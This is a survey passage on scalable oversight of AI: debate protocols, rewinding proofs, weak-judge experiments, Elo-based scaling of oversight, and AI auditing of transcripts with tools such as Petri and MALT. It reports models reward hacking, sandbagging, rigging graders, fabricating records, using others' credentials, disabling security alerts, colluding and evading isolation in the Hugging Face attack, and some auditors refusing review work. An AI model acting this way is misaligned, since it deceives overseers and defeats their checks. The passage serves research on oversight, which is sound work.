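One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves that, under such rules, the debater with the right answer has the higher expected payoff even if its computing time is limited. "Doubly efficient" means that both the debaters and the judge can finish in a reasonable time. However, this gives up the main advantage of the original debate, where Alice had to explain only the parts that Bob challenged. An AI system that wrote a large program would have to document why every piece worked and answer every plausible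 criticism in advance.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

In prover-estimator debate, Alice still divides her claim into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Instead, he estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and bets that his estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the part she picked, and human judgement settles the final round. Alice also earns a reward at the start if her answer fits Bob's estimate of the original claim.

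Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four parts, only one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one part is false and that each has a 75% chance of being true. He therefore gives the original claim no chance of being true, and Alice gets no reward at the start. If she bets that any one part is true, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, so obscuring the flaw gains her nothing on average, even though Bob never finds it.

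Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to little more than her correct answers earn her. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but only by a limited factor, which includes 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of parts in each claim. That term is about 4,000 for four parts and more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few parts.

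The proof that an honest Alice can win has stricter conditions. She must be able to answer every part of her own argument correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in its parts can't easily change the conclusion. If each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of changing, where *ρ* measures how sensitive the argument is to such errors.

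For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so *ρ* is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct is much less stable. If exactly one step, chosen at random, were wrong every time, each step would have only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion would always be unsupported, so *ρ* is 100.

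If a true argument is unstable, the protocol may reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an error on the safe side, but it would make the method less useful for long mathematical proofs or computer programs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole result. The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be so small that noise in training could easily hide it. The reward is 1 ÷ *ρ*^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of levels, so with *ρ* = 4 and ten levels it is about one four-millionth. The theorem also describes what happens once the debaters have settled into good strategies, which may never happen in real training.

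An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Rewinding a single AI system

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of which must be truthful. This is a strong assumption, because the purpose of oversight is to find out whether an AI system is truthful. They instead propose an interactive proof, in which one powerful but untrusted system tries to convince a much weaker checker by answering its questions.

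Classical interactive proofs work for computations that someone can write out mathematically. But a computation that matters for AI safety may consult something whose workings nobody can write down, such as a person's judgement. If the conclusion depends on every judgement, the checker has to check them all, so no efficient method can work for every computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that researchers have avoided this limit by assuming either an honest opponent, as in debate, or a robust computation.

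A computation is robust if changing a small share of the judgements would not change the result. Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that one mistake could reverse wouldn't mean much. Developers could make some tasks more robust by asking several people each question and using the majority answer.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this kind of proof cheaper by using the fact that developers control the computer an AI system runs on. They can save the system's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The system has no memory of the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit. Police get a similar advantage by interviewing two suspects in separate rooms. The protocol works roughly as follows:

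1. The AI system prepares a full record of the computation, including the human judgements it claims to have used, and the checker saves the system's state.
2. The checker asks for small pieces of the record, restoring the saved state before each question, and tests whether they follow the rules of the computation.
3. The checker picks some of the claimed judgements at random and compares them with real ones.

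If a false conclusion would require more than 10% of the claimed judgements to be false, 30 random checks would miss all the false ones less than 5% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

Guan and colleagues prove that an honest system always passes, while a false conclusion passes with a probability of at most one-third. Five separate runs reduce that limit to 1 in 243. This holds however capable the system is, and it doesn't depend on any AI system being truthful. But the computation must be robust, and rewinding must erase any information the system can store. The second condition may be hard to guarantee for agents with tools, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around OpenAI's attempt to isolate them.

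A small test used a digit classifier like the one in the 2018 debate experiment. The AI had to take a majority vote over up to 67 million partial views of an image, and the checker typically consulted the classifier only about 80 times. Producing the proof took about 60 times as long as calculating the answer directly. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the task was too simple to need their protocol, because the checker could have estimated the majority by sampling a similar number of views itself. They also assume that saving and restoring the AI's state requires no resources, which would not be true for a large model.

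The proof guarantees only that the AI system followed a particular procedure. For a legal contract, the procedure might be to ask a lawyer about every clause and combine the answers in a fixed way. Nobody has written such a procedure for deciding whether a new model is safe, and if a procedure is flawed, the protocol will confirm the wrong answers it produces.

### What each design asks of the judge

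The judge in the table may be a person, a program or a model trained to imitate people's verdicts.

| Design | The judge's task | Known way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Split a question into parts and combine the answers | Some questions don't split well; small errors add up |
| Recursive reward modelling | Rate finished work with the help of AI evaluators | A helper's blind spot affects the training of later systems |
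| AI critique | Decide whether each reported flaw is real | The critic invents flaws or leaves out real ones |
| Constitutional AI | Write the principles; an AI system applies them | The AI system misapplies a principle, and training reinforces the mistake |
| Debate | Settle the last point in dispute | A flaw exists, but neither debater can find it; the judge believes a convincing lie |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Check a disputed step in a fully written argument | Writing out the whole argument costs too much |
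| Prover-estimator debate | Settle the final bet about one part | It can reject true arguments that are unstable |
| Rewinding | Check random parts of a record against real judgements | The result depends on a few judgements, or the AI system keeps information that rewinding doesn't erase |

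## Testing whether weaker judges can supervise stronger models

Researchers can't yet test oversight on a superintelligence, so they set up a smaller version of the problem with the models they have. They pick questions with known answers, hide the answers from the judge, and use a judge that is less informed or less capable than the AI systems it supervises. If the judge gets more questions right with a method such as debate than without it, the method may be useful.

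In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a version called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than its supervisors but less capable than the experts who check the result. For instance, people without medical training might use an untrusted model to answer medical questions, and doctors would then mark the answers.

Researchers can put the judge at a disadvantage in two main ways. They can withhold information, for example by letting only the debaters read the story that the questions are about, or they can choose a less able judge, such as a smaller model or a person from outside the field. Withholding a text is easier, but *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it a poor proxy for a difference in ability. A debater can supply missing information by quoting the text, but quoting doesn't help when the judge can't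 follow the material, as with a difficult proof.

### Choosing a fair comparison

The simplest baseline is the judge answering alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes another, consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer while a weaker judge questions it. In many experiments, researchers make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

The choice of baseline can determine whether debate seems to work. Suppose a judge believes whatever the consultant says. If the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, the judge will be right 50% of the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, so is the judge. A debate that gave 65% accuracy would beat the first baseline and lose to the second.

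### The first debate experiments

In 2022, researchers found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. But Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when debaters could read a text that the judge could not, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, in which a single expert argues unopposed. Many errors in the consultancies occurred because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had a reason to point out.

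Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker models, acting as judges, answer questions about a text they could not see. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text, so some of the benefit probably came from the debaters quoting it.

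*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when researchers randomly assigned the answer the consultant argued for. Debate also beat the judge answering alone when the judge lacked a text the debaters could read, but the results of this comparison were mixed on the other tasks.

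These experiments tested debate, and Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that such experiments do not generalise to other oversight methods. Debates in ordinary language also vary widely, and Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine their limits in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

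### Code, logic and mathematics

Elasky and colleagues let the judge, a weaker model, see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and did not make any model defend an answer it thought was wrong. A proposer solved the problem, a critic chose whether to agree, and both then argued their case before the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out an abstract rule and producing the right grid. In one pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5%.

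They scored judges with a measure called macro-F1, because a judge can look accurate just by approving everything. The score for recognising right answers is

2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *a* is the number of right answers the judge approved, *b* the number of wrong answers it approved, and *c* the number of right answers it rejected. There is a matching score for recognising wrong answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60 out of 100 answers are right and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 60%. Its two scores are 120 ÷ 160 = 0.75 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

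Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 percentage points for the Gemini pair and 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, compared with a consultancy in which the model chose its own answer. On code, debate helped the stronger of two Qwen pairs by 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Debate made no significant difference for the weaker Qwen pair or for a pair of OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

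The critics in the two unsuccessful pairs were no better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also often stopped checking the work themselves. In the cases it decided correctly, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution 82% of the time after a full consultancy but only 31% after a full debate, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

A follow-up, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics and reported gains in five of eight combinations of task and model pair. It concludes that debate helps only when the judge's ability exceeds a threshold that depends on the task. This is a plausible hypothesis, but eight combinations are too few to establish it as a general rule.

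One of the five gains also disappears when debate is compared with showing the judge only the proposed answer. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the answer. Debate beat consultancy there only because the consultant's arguments lowered the judge's score. The other four gains remain under this comparison.

Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first response did about as well as those who also read the rebuttals, so the benefit seems to come from having an independent critic. In the design that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, by contrast, repeated replies are supposed to lead the judge to the weakest claim.

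One commenter on the follow-up called the method a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and worried that macro-F1 favoured it. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point. They answered the second by publishing accuracy figures, which showed that the choice of measure did not explain the gains. Accuracy rose by about 11 points on the puzzles for both pairs, 7.6 points on code for the stronger Qwen pair, and between 2.5 and 5 points in the two successful mathematics tests.

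A more serious problem is that judges often followed critics who were wrong. The stronger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must be because critics make more mistakes on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judging is "rubber stamping". They had found in an earlier paper that this judge nearly always checked the solution in the cases it got right, so a judge can apparently go through the steps of checking and still depend heavily on the critic.

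### Debate with people as judges

Human judges bring their own opinions, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. The 2023 experiment did not test whether debate could overcome strong opinions, because its judges began without them.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on 507 people. The questions covered ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. For each question, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, taking three turns each. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the subject.

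Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Accuracy reached 75% among answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but these made up little more than a quarter of all answers. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

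Debate helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Comparing people with AI is not quite fair, because people started at 41% and had far more room to improve than the two larger models, which started at about 85%.

The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a false general belief. With such a belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time, which fell to 8.1% after the debate. This may reflect how closely the model follows instructions more than how it would treat a mistake of its own.

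Adding more AI judges did not reliably help. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven with mixed models, the pattern reversed: minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion made the mixed panels more accurate, which is some support for using overseers that don't all share the same weaknesses.

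### Asking AI systems to resolve their own disagreements

Debate encourages AI systems to persuade the judge, and the more persuasive argument may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues propose disagreement resolution, in which two systems with different answers cooperate to find the crux, the claim or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either system can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The process stops when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives an answer.

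The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one of two strong models had initially answered correctly. The judges were two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who argue separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better strong model's first answer | 64.6% |

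Disagreement resolution did much better than standard debate, but debate was no better than picking between the two answers at random, which would have given 50% because one of them was always right. The gap also depended on the models. Disagreement resolution led by 21.3 points when GLM-4.6 worked with Kimi K2 Thinking, but by only 4.3 points when GPT-4o worked with Claude Sonnet 4. With the second pair, two separate consultants did better than either method.

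The strong models almost always reached agreement, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Accuracy therefore depended mainly on whether the models agreed on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason honestly, so the experiment was not designed to test whether a weak judge could catch a dishonest model.

### Why the results differ

The judges lacked different things in different experiments, and the researchers compared debate with different alternatives, so the results are hard to compare directly.

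| Experiment | Judge's disadvantage | Comparison | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Could not see the text | Consultancy | More accurate |
| Kenton and colleagues | Hidden text or less ability | Judge alone | Better with a hidden text; otherwise mixed |
| Elasky and colleagues | Less ability | Consultant that chose its own answer | Gains in five of eight cases |
| Carro and colleagues, people | Less knowledge | The same people before the debate | 41.3% to 57.6% |
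| Carro and colleagues, AI judges | Less ability | The same models before the debate | Mixed |
| Jiang and colleagues | Less ability | Two separate consultants | 49.2% against 57.0% |

The studies also used different questions. Jiang and colleagues kept only those on which two strong models disagreed, which removed the easy questions that both would have answered correctly. Elasky and colleagues included questions the proposer could solve.

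Both groups nevertheless found signs that debate works better with more capable judges. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the weakest judges with stronger ones, standard debate overtook disagreement resolution by about three points. Judges benefit from hearing both sides of an argument only if they can check it. This pattern is worrying for scalable oversight, because people will need the most help with work they are least able to check.

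Most of these experiments tested only whether debate improved verdicts. Developers would also want to use the verdicts in training, which gives debaters many chances to learn a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues report that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but that debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They also cite 2026 work by Kenton and colleagues as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. Each training round in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) has a solution, a critique and a rebuttal, and then the judge decides.

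### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In weak-to-strong generalisation, developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect judgements instead of trying to improve those judgements. They hope that the model will learn the intended task better than the supervisor knows it. This could work because the model may already have learned the relevant concepts in pretraining.

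Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a test of this idea in 2023. Researchers train a small model on correct answers and use it to label new examples, mistakes included. They then train a larger model on those labels. To find out how well the larger model could have done, they train another copy of it on correct answers. The performance gap recovered is

(result − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak).

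Suppose the weak supervisor is 60% accurate, the strong model reaches 72% after training on its labels, and the ceiling is 80%. The strong model has recovered (72 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 60%, of the gap. If it had copied its supervisor's answers exactly, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

The strong model may learn to imitate its supervisor's errors. Suppose one label in five is wrong. If the errors are random, the strong model can't predict them, and giving the true answer every time will match 80% of the labels. But if every error concerns the same recognisable kind of question, a model that learns to repeat the supervisor's mistakes can match 100%, so training rewards it for repeating them. A more capable model may be better at spotting such patterns, and a model trained on a lot of human writing may find human errors especially easy to imitate.

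*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) combines the method with debate. Two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, argued about each answer. Researchers trained four weak models, all versions of Qwen-7B, on the arguments and the correct labels. They then averaged the weak models' predictions to make labels for the strong model.

| Task | Weak supervisor | Trained on ordinary weak labels | Trained on labels made with debate | Ceiling | Gap recovered with debate |
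|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 76.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 69.2% |
| Commonsense reading | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 56.5% |
| Human preferences | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 70.0% |

Ordinary weak labels recovered between 30.4% and 51.3% of the gap, so debate helped on every task. But the gaps were only two to four percentage points wide, which makes small gains look large. In the last row, even the ceiling is about what guessing between two options would give, so recovering 70% of that gap means very little. The two models were also fairly similar in size, while a superintelligence might exceed its human supervisors by far more.

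### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to predict how often oversight will succeed as the difference in ability grows. They treat it as a contest between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and give both sides Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

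1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400)).

Equal ratings give a 50% chance. An overseer 400 points behind has a chance of 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at a particular oversight task. To relate them to general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They modeled skill at a task as flat until an AI system is capable enough to attempt it, then rising linearly with general ability, and leveling off once the system has mastered the task.

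The researchers tested four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret opponent through discussion. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. In the third game, one model inserts a hidden harmful function into a program and another tries to find it. In the fourth, a role-playing exercise, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

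Engels and colleagues also consider oversight in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then helps to check an even stronger one, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so the stages' success probabilities multiply. Suppose an overseer has an 800-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill. An opponent 800 points more capable would then be an even match, so oversight would have a 50% chance of success. With four stages of 200 points instead, each overseer would be 600 points ahead and have about a 97% chance of success. The chance that all four stages succeed would be 0.97⁴, or about 88%.

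Splitting oversight into stages helps only if the task favours the overseer. Suppose the overseer had no such advantage and the opponent was 400 points more capable. A single stage would succeed about 9% of the time. With four stages of 100 points, each would have a 36% chance of success, and all four would succeed less than 2% of the time.

For an opponent 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of stages, the estimated chances of success were:

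| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Finding hidden code | 10.0% |
| Preventing escape | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher figure does not by itself show that it is much safer. All four figures fall further as the opponent becomes stronger.

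How the ratings changed with ability is more encouraging for debate. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. In the code game, greater ability helped the side hiding the function more than the side looking for it, mainly because stronger models more often wrote programs that worked. Their working programs were no better at fooling the overseer.

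These estimates depend on several strong assumptions. Engels and colleagues tested individual contests, then calculated results for several stages by assuming that a mistake at one stage does not affect the next. The hidden functions were often obvious to people, and a simulated escape is very different from a real one. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like. The games also used models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-4o.

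Engels and colleagues suggest that the same method, applied to more realistic tests, could estimate the probability of losing control of powerful AI. The current figures can't be used that way, so a 9.4% oversight success rate in the escape game does not mean that a real superintelligence would have a 90.6% chance of escaping.

### What these tests can't show about deception

In most of these experiments, models defended false answers because researchers told them to. Engels and colleagues also instructed models to deceive in their games. A model that deceived its judge without being told to could choose when to lie, and researchers don't know how closely its behaviour would resemble that of a model following instructions.

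A judge's average score can hide a weakness that a deceptive model would exploit. Suppose a judge catches every false answer on 19 subjects and none on a twentieth. If a test spreads false answers evenly across the subjects, the judge catches 95% of them. But it would never catch a model that knew about the weakness and lied only about the twentieth subject.

Evaluation awareness could also inflate a judge's score, because a deceptive model might lie only outside experiments. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) notes that a model can follow the instructions of a debate and still be deceptive and wrong.

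Debate also depends on the two sides remaining opponents. If the critic agreed to overlook a flaw, a judge that relied on the critic would probably miss it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, but they did not test this. The possibility is harder to dismiss after the attack on Hugging Face, in which some agents risked their own tasks to help others.

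Researchers can count a judge's mistakes only if they know the right answers. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of an AI system writing a long report on public policy or scientific experiments that people don't understand well enough to check. For such work, researchers have to assume that a judge who does well on questions with known answers will also do well.

Training models to deceive would be a more demanding test than telling them to. Engels and colleagues think it would also be more realistic, but they could not do it for all the models they tested because many were proprietary. Even with this training, researchers would be testing only the kinds of deception they had thought to train, and a model that became deceptive by accident might deceive in other ways.

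## Using AI to audit models and read their records

In most of the debate experiments, a judge assessed one answer at a time. An auditor may have to search thousands of transcripts, each recording what a model read, wrote and did during a task. People can't read that much, so developers and outside investigators use AI auditors. The main question is how often those auditors are wrong.

### How an AI audit works

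A full audit has six steps:

1. People define the behaviour they are looking for, such as lying to users.
2. An AI system writes scenarios in which a model might behave that way.
3. The model works through the scenarios.
4. Another AI system scores the transcripts.
5. People read a sample of the transcripts and check the scores.
6. They report how often the scores were wrong.

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates most of the work up to the fourth step. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a short description of a situation. An AI auditor turns it into a full scenario, playing the user and making up the results when the model being tested tries to use a tool. Other models then score the transcript.

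Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains how researchers write good seeds. They list many ways a model could misbehave, including some that only future models might be capable of, and draft a seed for each. They try the drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, then read the transcripts and fix whatever went wrong. Some of the resulting scenarios give several agents a chance to collude, and others give the model private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing.

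Anthropic ran each of that version's 181 seeds with two different auditors, producing 362 transcripts for every model it tested. Three models from different companies then scored all the transcripts. The scores run from 0 to 1 but are useful mainly for comparing models, because more tempting scenarios would raise every model's score. The transcripts also showed, as the scores did not, that Grok 4, more often than any other model tested, did something nobody had asked for and then misrepresented it when questioned.

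Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. An outsider might reasonably distrust a test that a company wrote for its own products. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic transferred the tool's development to an independent non-profit in May 2026.

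### Fixed tests, observation and adversarial auditing

In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described how the company combines audits with two other kinds of evidence.

When OpenAI finds a fault in a model, it often builds a fixed test for that fault and runs it on later models. The tests for its GPT-6.2 models check, for example, whether an agent gets around an explicit refusal or hides an obstacle that stopped it from finishing a task. Fixed tests make models easy to compare, but they only cover faults that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model that failed in new ways when staff began using it for long tasks. OpenAI's tests had missed these failures, so the company paused access to the model and built new tests based on those failures.

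OpenAI also observes models during training and while its own staff use them for work. One agent, told not to send messages on the chat service Slack, took this to include security alerts and disabled them. Observation can reveal such problems without anyone inventing a scenario, but rare faults may take a long time to appear. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 sessions, OpenAI would need to watch about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance that it happens at least once, and the monitors could still miss it. Safeguards that block an action also prevent observers from learning what the model would have done next.

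OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for faults that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. An auditor changes the task or its surroundings, sees how the model responds and adapts its next attempt. Auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. OpenAI adds a fixed test for each confirmed finding that its existing tests don't cover.

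A search of this kind can prove that a fault exists, but OpenAI can't use it to estimate how often users will encounter the fault, because the auditor was trying to provoke it. If the auditor finds nothing, the model may be safe or the search may have been poor.

### Testing the auditors on labelled transcripts

To measure an auditor's mistakes, researchers need transcripts whose correct labels they know. METR (2025) built MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. It focuses on reward hacking and on sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. A model that sandbagged in a test could make its developers underestimate how dangerous it was.

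METR searched its existing records for reward hacking by looking for odd scores and suspicious words, then had people review the results. They found 103 cases in which a model had tried to get around a task's rules without being told to. METR also found 32 cases of models giving up early, which might have had innocent causes, but no clear cases of sandbagging without instructions. It therefore told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hold back in other ways. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the auditor's job too easy, so METR had another model remove the mentions.

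An auditor rates how suspicious each transcript is, and researchers treat transcripts rated above a chosen cut-off as bad. A lower cut-off catches more misbehaviour but causes more false alarms. One measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off is the chance that an auditor will rate a random bad transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. METR's best auditors scored 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. When METR set the cut-off to give a 5% false-positive rate, the best auditors caught 80% to 90% of the bad transcripts.

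Access to the chain of thought helped a great deal in detecting sandbagging but made little difference in detecting reward hacking. A model that cheats usually leaves evidence in its code, while a deliberate mistake can look the same as an accidental one.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one easy case, OpenAI's o3 had rigged its grader to pass every answer and stated this in its reasoning. Every auditor that reviewed the case recognised the rigging. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they used METR's wording to keep the two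 studies comparable.

These figures may overstate how well the auditors perform. METR warns that its examples of instructed sandbagging are often obvious, and that uninstructed sandbagging might be subtler. It has also published about two-thirds of the transcripts, so newer auditors could have been trained on some of them.

### What happens when bad transcripts are rare

Even if an auditor did as well in ordinary use as it did on MALT, most of its flags could be wrong. Suppose a company has a million transcripts, of which 1,000 are bad, and uses an auditor that catches 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would flag 800 bad transcripts and 49,950 harmless ones, so less than 2% of its flags would be right.

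In general, if *p* is the share of transcripts that are bad, *s* the share of bad ones the auditor catches and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*s* × *p* ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

If half the transcripts were bad, 94% of the same auditor's flags would be correct. A test set with many bad transcripts can therefore make an auditor's flags look far more reliable than they will be in ordinary use.

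Checking 50,750 flags by hand at ten minutes each would take about 8,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. A company could instead send the flagged transcripts to a second auditor of the same quality. If the two auditors make their mistakes independently, the second also flags 640 of the 800 bad transcripts and about 2,500 of the harmless ones. About a fifth of the remaining flags are then correct, and people could check them all in around 520 hours. But the second auditor misses another 160 bad transcripts. The company could catch more by acting when either auditor raises a flag, but it would then get nearly twice as many false alarms as with one auditor.

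| Rule | Bad transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor flags it | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| Both auditors flag it | 640 | About 2,500 | 20% |
| Either auditor flags it | 960 | About 97,400 | 1.0% |

The last two rows assume independence, which is optimistic for two auditors built from similar models.

### Estimating how common a fault is

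Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for jobs where it is very important to catch nearly every case. An estimate can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong, as long as people know the error rates and correct for them. If the auditor flags a share *q* of all transcripts, the share that is really bad is

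*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

In the example, the auditor flags 5.075% of the transcripts, so the estimate is (0.05075 − 0.05) ÷ (0.8 − 0.05) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

This method works much better for common faults than for rare ones. Suppose the company believes the false-positive rate is 4.9% when it is really 5%. Its estimate for the rare fault rises to 0.23%, more than double the true figure. If the fault were present in 10% of transcripts, the same mistake would give an estimate of 10.1%. MALT contains 1,014 harmless transcripts that people have checked, too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 5% from one of 4.9%.

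Checking a random sample of the flags by hand gives a better estimate for rare faults. If people check 1,000 of the 50,750 flags, they should find about 16 that are correct. That implies roughly 800 bad transcripts among all the flags, and dividing by the 80% catch rate gives an estimated total of 1,000. The estimate will vary by about a quarter through chance. It no longer depends on knowing the exact false-positive rate, but it still depends on the catch rate, which could be lower in real use than on MALT.

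None of this helps find the 200 bad transcripts the auditor missed. If ten transcripts each contained evidence of a serious plot, and the auditor had an independent 80% chance of catching each one, it would catch all ten only about 11% of the time. Lowering the cut-off would help with borderline cases, but METR thinks some sandbagging leaves no evidence in the transcript, and no cut-off can catch that. For a fault such as careless coding, a company may only need to know the rate and whether it is falling, but that isn't enough when a single missed case could be disastrous.

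### Reading the Hugging Face transcripts

The people who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had to work out what hundreds of agents had done and why, rather than search for rare misbehaviour. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of word fragments long. Even if each had been only one million fragments long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 30 years of full-time work to finish them.

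METR had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these often managed teams of other agents. OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million word fragments a minute. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits paid for analysing the agents' messages to one another. At that price, reading a million transcripts would cost about $300 million, so few companies could afford to read transcripts this closely as a routine check.

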